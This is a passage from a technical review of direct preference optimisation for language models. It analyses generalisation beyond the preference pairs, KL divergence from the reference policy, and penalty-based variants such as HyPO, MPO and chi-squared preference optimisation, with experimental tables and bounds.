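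Annotators compare only A with B and prefer A 73.1% of the time. With unlimited labels and $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$.

| Prompt | Share of requests | Completion that gains | Probability before | Probability after | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | A | 50% | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| Rare | 1% | D | 0.1% | 95.7% | 6.4 |
| Average | | | | | 0.17 |

On the common prompt, the policy matches the ideal optimum exactly, and the average KL looks harmless. But on the rare prompt, the policy almost reverses the reference policy's behaviour, and the KL is more than three times the 2-nat limit for the ideal optimum with rewards between −1 and 1. If the feature were absent from the rare prompt, the KL there would be zero and the DPO loss would be the same.

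An evaluation can easily miss prompts outside the preference data. If one type of prompt makes up one request in a thousand, a random test set of 256 prompts has a 77% chance of containing none of that type.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO and PPO transfer to a different kind of text. They used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts to train summarisers based on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The models then summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's own. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of the comparisons and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%.

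On Reddit posts at temperature 0, DPO had won about 61% and PPO 57%, so DPO's lead grew on news articles. PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use. The result favours DPO, but the comparison leaves out the model before preference training, so it doesn't show how much either method improved news summaries. It also measured quality, not KL. Rafailov and colleagues call the result "initial evidence" and ask for a more comprehensive study.

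Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table shows Llama's win rates against the datasets' summaries before and after DPO on Reddit preferences.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Reddit, before DPO | Reddit, after DPO | News, before DPO | News, after DPO |
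|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 59.6% | 85.2% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| Reddit and news | 61.6% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| News | 66.2% | 67.8% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

When the supervised stage used only Reddit posts, DPO added 26 points on Reddit and 2 on news. When that stage also included news articles, DPO with the same preference data added 26 points on Reddit and 11 on news. The preference data thus transferred much better to news when the reference policy had already learned to summarise news articles.

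The comparison with reinforcement learning is less favourable to DPO than in 2023. With Reddit data alone, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains on fresh samples scored by a reward model, had win rates of 62.6% on Reddit and 58.8% on news. This was far below DPO on Reddit but 20 points above it on news. With mixed supervised data, DPO led by 8 points on news. DPO's drop from Reddit to news also depended on the base model. After training on Reddit alone, its win rate was 47 points lower on news for Llama and 1 point lower for OLMo.

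DPO can also transfer better than supervised training. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared the two on multimodal reasoning tasks with equal amounts of data. DPO improved more slowly at first on the answer format used in training but did better when the test required a different format. Adding a supervised loss to DPO gave the best results.

### How well the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers

Other work tests whether the preferences DPO learns apply beyond its training pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO models and separate reward models on the same preference pairs. They then measured how often each model gave the higher reward to the preferred answer in new pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

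The main experiment used three instruction-tuned models and three training sets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Each trained model was tested on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The figures below are averages over the training sets.

| Model | Implicit reward, same dataset | Separate reward model, same dataset | Implicit reward, other datasets | Separate reward model, other datasets |
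|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were equally accurate on average. On other datasets, the separate reward model was about 3 points better on average and was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. But most of the lost accuracy was common to both. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit reward lost 13 points on the other datasets and the separate reward model lost 10.

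The accuracy gap was largest on datasets far from the training data. After training on HH-RLHF, for instance, DPO's implicit reward was 5 points worse on Nectar. The implicit reward did better in some individual results. With Gemma-2B trained on Arena, it ranked UltraFeedback and Nectar pairs about 1 point more accurately.

Other datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. To change the prompts, they trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles labelled by the same annotators. DPO's implicit reward was again less accurate. In the original DPO paper, the DPO model produced better news summaries than the PPO model. The two results are compatible because a PPO model's quality depends on how well the reinforcement learning worked as well as on its reward model.

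The cause of the gap is uncertain. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that generating good answers is harder to learn than telling good answers from bad ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points instead to DPO's lack of a constraint that keeps the policy optimal for an explicit reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), researchers have mostly tried to improve how well explicit reward models generalise, and similar work on the implicit reward is still rare.

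These accuracies depend only on the sign of the margin, so they don't reveal the KL on the new prompts.

### What prompts without labels can add

RLHF can train on prompts that have no preference labels, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates. Suppose RLHF trains the policy from the two-prompt example on both prompts, with a reward model that scores A one point above B and gives C and D equal rewards. The KL penalty now covers the rare prompt, so the best $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0.57. On the rare prompt, D's probability drops from 95.7% to 22.5% and the KL drops from 6.4 nats to 1.0, but A's probability on the other prompt also falls, from 73% to 64%.

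The unlabelled prompt brings the policy somewhat closer to the reference again, but it contains no information about whether C or D is better. That information still comes from a reward model trained on other prompts. If the reward model wrongly scored D ten points above C, the best $\theta$ would be 1 again.

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, make the same distinction in a bound on how much true reward a policy falls short of the best one. For a method that uses only the prompts and completions in the preference data, such as DPO, the shortfall is at most

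$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a.$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from using a finite list of prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from using only the completions in the data. Sampling and scoring new completions removes $\varepsilon_a$, and adding unlabelled prompts reduces $\varepsilon_s$. Neither changes $\varepsilon_r$, which falls only with better preference data or a better reward model.

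The bound is more useful as a list of errors than as a guarantee. It sets $\beta$ to zero, so it doesn't concern KL. The definition of $\varepsilon_s$ covers every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 on the listed prompts and 1 on all others. So if prompts rarely repeat, $\varepsilon_s$ is close to 1 and the bound permits any policy.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on small synthetic problems with a known reward. The table gives the shortfall in true reward, averaged over random seeds.

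| Task | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, ten times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward share features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The linear tasks had 20 labelled pairs and four possible completions, and the neural task had 50 pairs and ten completions. In the linear tasks, most of the improvement came from scoring every completion of the prompts already in the data. In the neural task, slightly more than half of the improvement came from the extra prompts. With twice as many prompts as pairs, the shortfall had already fallen to 0.197. A language model has far more possible completions, so these results support the direction of the effect but not its size in language models.

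DPO can also use new prompts if a model, rather than a person, labels the answers. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two further rounds on a different set of prompts. In each round the model wrote eight answers per prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a new pair. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with rewards from a separate reward model, and to 11.1% with DPO's own implicit reward.

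Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO model could make good use of unlabelled prompts by labelling its own answers. This result suggests that it can, but that it benefits much less than it would from a separate reward model. Part of the improvement may come from training on the model's own recent answers instead of from the new prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues created preferences for the news articles by marking a larger model's summaries as chosen and the dataset's original summaries as rejected. After supervised training and DPO on these synthetic data, Llama won 78.5% of the news comparisons, compared with 38.3% after training on Reddit alone. The method adds information about news summaries, but the preferences are the larger model's, and the trained models' answers became much less varied.

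### Skills that the preference data do not test

Preference training can damage skills that the preference data don't cover. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and on mathematical problems from MetaMathQA. They then trained it for one epoch on dialogue preferences from HH-RLHF. The table shows accuracy before and after, with IPO for comparison.

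| Benchmark | Before preference training | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

After DPO, the model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers on MATH. IPO did slightly worse than DPO on both mathematical tests, so its finite target margin on dialogue pairs did not preserve performance on other prompts. The same paper's method, which adds a penalty computed on the earlier training data, avoided most of this loss.

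Such losses aren't inevitable. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran the supervised stage on the chosen dialogue answers instead, and DPO then raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0% and the average over a broad set of benchmarks from 58.3% to 62.0%. The results may differ because a model loses what it gained from recent specialised training more easily than general ability. Each comparison rests on one set of results for a single 7B model from 2023, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

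The regressions also don't prove that the KL was large. If a model samples its answers, a fall in accuracy from 64.8% to 58.9% requires an average KL of only about 0.007 nats. Even a policy that satisfied the ideal limit on mathematical prompts could therefore have lost this much accuracy.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares a model for data that differ from its training set. It minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data, rather than the average loss on those data alone. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) compares several versions of DPO based on this or related ideas. Two 2025 methods, WDPO and KLDPO, allow for changes in the whole distribution of preference data. Others allow for a different mix of user groups or for wrong labels.

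Jian and Yang designed TPO to handle three kinds of change at once:

- For changes in the mix of groups, training gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- For changes in the prompts, it shifts each prompt's embedding (the vectors that represent its text inside the model) a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the shifted version.
- For changes in the preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\varrho$ of the labels could flip.

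The third part changes the loss on a pair to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varrho\,\max(\beta m, 0).$$

If $\varrho$ is between 0 and 1/2, the loss has a minimum at a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varrho}{\varrho}$. With $\varrho = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 29 nats, the same margin DPO would reach with unlimited labels if 95% of them agreed. TPO therefore prevents the infinite margins that single labels cause.

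In the main experiment, Jian and Yang built preference pairs from a dataset of emotional texts and measured how often the implicit reward ranked them correctly. They shifted the prompts by replacing words with synonyms. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the figures in brackets are the accuracy in the worst of six groups.

| Test data | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 86.9% (77.8%) | 87.0% (85.1%) |
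| Prompts with synonyms | 83.2% (77.0%) | 85.5% (82.6%) |
| All three changes together | 82.6% (76.4%) | 85.3% (79.9%) |

TPO helps most in the worst group, but most of that advantage is present even when the test data match the training data. It reduced the drop in average accuracy caused by synonyms from 3.7 points to 1.5, but synonyms are a mild change compared with moving from Reddit posts to news or from dialogue to mathematics. In separate runs on Llama-3.1-8B, TPO's best setting raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 75.4% to 79.6%, while scores on most other benchmarks changed by about a point or less.

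TPO also comes with a theorem for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. If the data cover those features well enough, the trained parameters approach the best ones for the robust objective as the smallest group grows. The theorem bounds the parameter error but not KL. This bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs in that group.

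The method also does not restore the missing KL limit for nearby prompts. Jian and Yang keep the two completions in each pair fixed when they shift the prompt, so the loss still constrains only the ratio between those completions.

### Refusals and honesty on new prompts

Developers can't list every harmful request, so safety training relies on preferences carrying over to requests outside the training data. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. They scored safety as the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag.

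When OLMo-3-7B was first fine-tuned on supervised data from both areas, DPO on cybercrime preferences raised its safety score from 43% to 83% on cybercrime and from 39% to 66% on violence, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over. When both training stages used only cybercrime data, the scores after DPO were 55% on cybercrime and 58% on violence. The model did no worse on violence than on cybercrime, but its cybercrime score was 28 points lower than with supervised data from both areas.

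A model may learn very little about safety from general preference data. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on the safety comparisons in RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models.

| Training data | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 33% | 38% |
| UltraFeedback | 51% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | 68% | 74% |

After training on Arena conversations, both kinds of reward scored the wrong answer higher in most of these comparisons. Training on HH-RLHF gave better results, but DPO's implicit reward still scored the wrong answer higher in almost a third of the pairs. The test is small, and models with more than the 2 billion parameters used here may do better.

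Jiang and colleagues report some encouraging evidence on honesty. In the runs where mathematical accuracy fell, DPO on dialogue preferences raised one score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 31.2% to 35.1%. The paper describes this benchmark as relevant to the dialogue data, so it tests fairly close transfer.

None of these improvements follows from the KL guarantee. If a model learns to prefer refusing or answering honestly on one set of prompts, that preference can extend to other prompts, fade there or reverse, and the DPO loss can be the same in all three cases. For example, the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues measured carried over to held-out prompts.

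Enforcing a low KL on new prompts would solve only part of this problem. It would help preserve refusals the reference policy already gives, although a policy can lose many of them even at a small KL. If the reference policy complies with a harmful request or repeats a falsehood, staying close to it preserves that behaviour too.

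## Changes to the loss that act beyond the pairs

A developer who wants a KL limit without collecting new labels has to add something to the DPO loss that responds to completions outside the pairs. Suppose training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,D(\pi),$$

where $D$ is a penalty that is zero at the reference policy and never negative. Training starts with every margin at zero, so the total loss starts at $\log 2$. The DPO loss can't fall below zero, so any policy whose total loss is no higher than at the start satisfies

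$$D(\pi) \le \frac{\log 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}.$$

This limit holds without coverage, conflicting labels or an exact minimum. How useful it is depends on what $D$ measures and which completions it is measured on.

### A KL penalty on the model's own samples

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses the reverse KL as the penalty. This choice follows from their coverage theorems. The guarantee they prove for RLHF would also hold for DPO if one could remove every policy with a KL above $2R'/\beta$ and run DPO on the rest. Nobody can filter a language model's possible weights this way, so they turn the constraint into a penalty. The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be tuned because the reward bound $R'$ is unknown.

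Each HyPO update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Take prompts from the same dataset and let the current model write new completions for them.
3. Multiply the log-probability of each new completion by its log-ratio, treating the log-ratio as a fixed number.
4. Change the parameters to lower the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these products.

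The third step looks odd but gives the right gradient. Differentiating the KL produces

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the last term is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. If a developer instead differentiated the average log-ratio of the samples directly, only that last term would remain, and the penalty would have no effect on average.

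In the earlier example, unlimited comparisons of A with B left C's probability undetermined. With a very small $\lambda$, HyPO keeps A $e$ times as likely as B and sets C's probability to minimise the KL. C then gets 22% if its reference probability is 0.2, and stays at about one in a million if that is its reference probability. A larger $\lambda$ also weakens the preference the labels support. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, A's share of the combined probability of A and B falls from 73% to 63%.

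However, the penalty hardly affects the margins of rare completions. Removing a rejected summary with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ and scaling up everything else adds about $10^{-20}$ nats to the penalty, so a single label can push the pair's margin to infinity. This does little harm, since the model almost never wrote that summary. The penalty also prevents the removed probability from moving to text that the reference policy would never produce.

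HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses to predict rewards. But the model has to generate text throughout training and the reference model has to score it, so developers can't compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance.

### HyPO's measured effect

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, using Pythia models trained for one epoch with LoRA. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

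| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The KL fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, while quality improved. The win rate gain is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller one's gain of 4 points is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with the same setup.

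A KL of 27 nats is also still large. It is at least 0.5 nats per token over at most 53 tokens, and it exceeds the ideal limit of 20 nats for rewards between −1 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty reduces the KL to a level set by $\lambda$, and that level may differ from the one that is optimal under the original objective. The comparison also does not show whether DPO with a higher $\beta$ or fewer steps would have reached the same quality at 27 nats.

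In a longer run, the researchers trained the 2.8B model for five epochs and measured its KL on 300 validation prompts. HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO as training continued. This would be expected if DPO's margins keep growing on labels it has already fitted, since HyPO's penalty grows with the KL while the DPO gradient shrinks.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, changing only the last four layers to save computation.

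| Benchmark | Before | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench, average score out of 10 | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.9% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.5% |

DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and HyPO avoided most of that drop. The other differences between the two methods are small. HyPO didn't prevent the slight drop in mathematics, possibly because its samples came from UltraFeedback prompts. The penalty needs no labels, so a developer could compute it on mathematical prompts too, or any others where the model should stay close to the reference.

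### Likelihood terms on fixed completions

Generating text during training is expensive, and many methods avoid it by using the forward KL. Only one part of the forward KL depends on the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising it is therefore the same as supervised training on completions from the reference policy, which a developer can sample once and store. This is the theoretical version of "DPO plus supervised loss".

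Jiang, Huang and Wei propose a variant called maximum preference optimization (MPO). In place of samples from the reference policy, Jiang and colleagues use the supervised data that trained it, and they add a similar term for pretraining data. They also replace the logarithmic DPO loss with the average of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},$$

which training tries to raise. This share lies between 0 and 1, so its average can improve by at most 1. If the supervised term has weight $\beta$ and the pretraining term is left out, a policy that improves the total objective can lose at most $1/\beta$ nats of average log-probability on the supervised data, or 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. No reference probabilities appear in the objective, so MPO doesn't need the reference model in memory during training. This is the method that preserved most of the mathematical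 accuracy that DPO and IPO lost after training on dialogue.

In the example with A, B and C, a small forward-KL term keeps C at exactly its reference share, whether that is 20% or one in a million. The term therefore resolves the ambiguity in the DPO loss when each completion has its own probability. When completions share parameters, changes that lower the DPO loss may also move probability off the support of the reference policy, and the forward KL penalises this only weakly. The table shows how much probability a policy could move to a single 53-token string with a reference probability of $10^{-249}$ without raising the total loss above its starting value.

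| Weight $\lambda$ | With a forward KL penalty | With a reverse KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1.2% |

These are worst cases, but they show what a developer gives up by using the cheaper samples.

Developers can also apply the supervised loss to the chosen completions in the pairs. This directly opposes likelihood displacement, but it pulls the policy towards the distribution of chosen answers instead of the reference policy. In the example, if the reference policy produces both completions in each pair, the chosen ones are A 53% of the time, B 36% and C 10%. These frequencies lie between the reference policy's 40%, 40% and 20% and the ideal optimum's 70%, 26% and 5%, so the term itself contains some preference information. It does less to keep the policy close to the reference on answers that no annotator chose.

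A likelihood term on the pairs can also make the margin finite. Fisch and colleagues analyse a single pair with one label and add $-\gamma$ times the log-probability of each of its two completions to the DPO loss. Holding the chosen completion's probability fixed, the rejected one's stops falling where the two forces on it balance, at a margin of

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma} - 1\right).$$

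With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this is 22 nats. The formula matches the one for a run that stops when its gradient falls below a tolerance, with $\gamma$ in place of the tolerance. But a true forward KL weights the rejected completion by its reference probability. If that probability is $10^{-20}$, the same calculation gives a margin of about 480 nats. The finite margin in their analysis thus depends on computing the term on the pairs, which leaves the rest of the distribution unconstrained.

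### Why a supervised term falls short of pessimism

The argument for adding a forward KL is that it makes DPO pessimistic. A pessimistic learner would solve the following problem, where $r$ ranges over the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

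This is hard to compute for a language model, but reversing the order makes it easy. For any one reward function $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ improves on the reference by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, as in the ideal case. Taking the minimum over rewards afterwards therefore selects the reward function whose optimal policy has the smallest forward KL. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss makes this selection.

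The two orders agree if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues point out that convexity is unrealistic for neural networks and that the guarantees for DPO plus supervised loss depend on it.

In an example with two completions, the reference policy gives each 50%, and the labels don't determine whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0, 1). The pessimistic policy stays at 50% each, because any change would make the worst case worse. The reversed order selects one of the two reward functions, which tie. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gives one completion 88%, and if the other was the better one, the mean reward drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If the set also contained the average, (0.5, 0.5), the reversed order would select it, because the optimal policy for that reward function is the reference policy. The example shows that the equivalence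 needs the same convexity condition, although Fisch and colleagues state it for a general set of reward functions in their Theorem 2.

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a formal lower bound. In their construction, the reference policy gives half its probability to a safe completion with a medium reward, and two rare completions look identical in the data although one is excellent and the other worthless. With probability at least 6%, none of the $n$ labelled pairs contains either rare completion. DPO plus supervised loss may then choose the wrong reward function. If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.054 for 10,000 pairs, the resulting policy's mean reward is at least 1/16 below that of always giving the safe completion. A higher $\beta$ reduces this shortfall but limits the policy's improvement elsewhere, and the shortfall then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$.

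The safe policy is only twice as likely as the reference policy to give its answer, so the data cover it well. The supervised term therefore can't provide a single-policy guarantee in general. The result is weaker as a prediction about real training, because the policy class in the construction contains only two policies and the method fails by breaking a tie the wrong way. A language model can represent many policies in between, including the reference policy, and the proof doesn't establish how often training would end near a bad one.

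### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

In the earlier regret bound, a mean squared reward error of $\varepsilon$ contributes $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}\,\varepsilon}$ for the trained policy $\hat\pi$, whose average probability ratio $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ the DPO loss doesn't limit. A KL penalty grows too slowly to offset this term. If the penalty is $\beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ instead, then

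$$\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}\,\varepsilon} - \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{4\beta}$$

however large $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ becomes. The coefficient of the trained policy has disappeared from the bound. Up to constants, this penalty is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues build it into DPO by repeating the original derivation with a different penalty. Write $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and penalise the average, over completions from the reference policy, of

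$$f(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2 + z\log z.$$

The first part gives the chi-squared divergence and the second the ordinary KL. At the optimum, raising the probability of any completion must bring the same net gain, which means that

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{constant} = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two completions are compared, as it does in DPO. Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) therefore uses the DPO loss with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$. The chi-squared divergence alone would not work, because its optimal policy can give some completions zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails. Adding any positive amount of KL prevents this.

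The new link greatly lowers the highest possible ratio. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one completion has a ratio of 1 or less. Rewards differ by at most $R$, so every ratio $z$ above 1 satisfies $z + \log z \le 1 + R/\beta$, and hence $z \le 1 + R/\beta$. The same argument gives $z \le e^{R/\beta}$ for DPO's ideal optimum.

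| $\beta$ | Largest ratio with $\chi$PO's penalty, $R = 1$ | Largest ratio with KL alone, $R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |
| 0.005 | 201 | about $10^{87}$ |

A ratio of at most 11 also keeps the KL below 2.4 nats.

The construction with the two rare completions shows the benefit. The table uses 100 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. About 13% of the time, no pair contains either rare completion, and the learned reward may then rank them in the wrong order. Both optimal policies below use that same wrong reward.

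| Completion | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | Optimum with KL | Optimum with $\chi$PO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare and worthless | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common and worthless | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The mean true reward is 0.26 under the reference policy, 0.20 with the KL penalty, and 0.47 with $\chi$PO's penalty. The safe completion, which appears in the data, loses probability with the KL penalty and gains it with $\chi$PO's.

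### What the new link leaves open

These comparisons are between ideal optima, where the reward has a value for every completion, but the $\chi$PO loss still depends only on the pairs. In the running example with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited comparisons of A with B, a policy that gives A 7.1%, B 2.9% and the unseen C 90% minimises the $\chi$PO loss exactly. Unlike in DPO, multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same number changes the loss, but a different split between A and B can always compensate.

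$\chi$PO's link also discourages large increases in a completion's probability much more than large decreases. At $\beta = 0.05$, a chosen completion that starts at its reference probability has to gain only 3.6 nats of log-probability to raise $\beta(z+\log z)$ by 2, compared with 40 nats under DPO. But a rejected completion that starts at its reference probability has to lose about 39 nats to lower the same quantity by 2, because $\log z$ dominates when $z$ is small. If both completions have fallen far below their reference probabilities, $\chi$PO's update is almost the same as DPO's. In the experiments on likelihood displacement, much of the margin came from decreases.

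Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues deals with unseen completions by assumption. It requires that:

- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R$, and the reference policy produces the pairs
- the policy class contains the ideal optimum for the combined penalty
- for every policy in the class and any two completions of a prompt, the values of $\beta(z+\log z)$ differ by at most $V$, where $V\ge R$

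With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean reward of the trained policy then falls short of that of any other policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

The first term is the reward error on completions that $\pi^*$ produces. The second comes from staying near the reference policy, and the third from over-optimisation. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters. For instance, a policy that samples four answers from the reference policy and returns the best has a coverage coefficient of at most 4, so $\chi$PO can compete with it even if other policies have very large coefficients.

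The last assumption does for $\chi$PO what a bounded reward model does for RLHF. It directly rules out the policy that gives C a 90% probability when C's reference probability is one in a million. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild, since the ideal optimum satisfies it with $V = 2R$ and one could in principle discard every policy that doesn't. Discarding policies this way under DPO would still allow ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, so the smaller bound depends on the new link. In practice they clip the difference within each training pair at $2R$. Clipping removes the incentive to enlarge a margin indefinitely, but it has no effect on completions outside the pairs.

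The bound is also far from informative at ordinary dataset sizes. With $R = 1$, $V = 2$, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*} = 4$ and a value of 1,000 for the logarithm, bringing the first term down to 0.1 would require about 87 million pairs, even without the unstated constant. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which near-unanimous labels give little information about the exact size of a reward difference. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is unknown, and choosing $\beta$ without it replaces $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}$ with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ in the bound. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can obtain a guarantee from single-policy coverage alone if preferences don't come from a single reward function.

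They also analyse a version that avoids the third assumption. It trains an explicit reward model with bounded outputs, then optimises the policy against it with a chi-squared penalty, using PPO or a similar algorithm. The penalty now applies to completions the policy generates, on prompts that need no labels. This loses the convenience that made DPO attractive, and it suggests that the missing samples are as much of a problem as the choice of divergence.

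### Chi-squared preference optimisation in practice

Huang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation task in experiments they call preliminary. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
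| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

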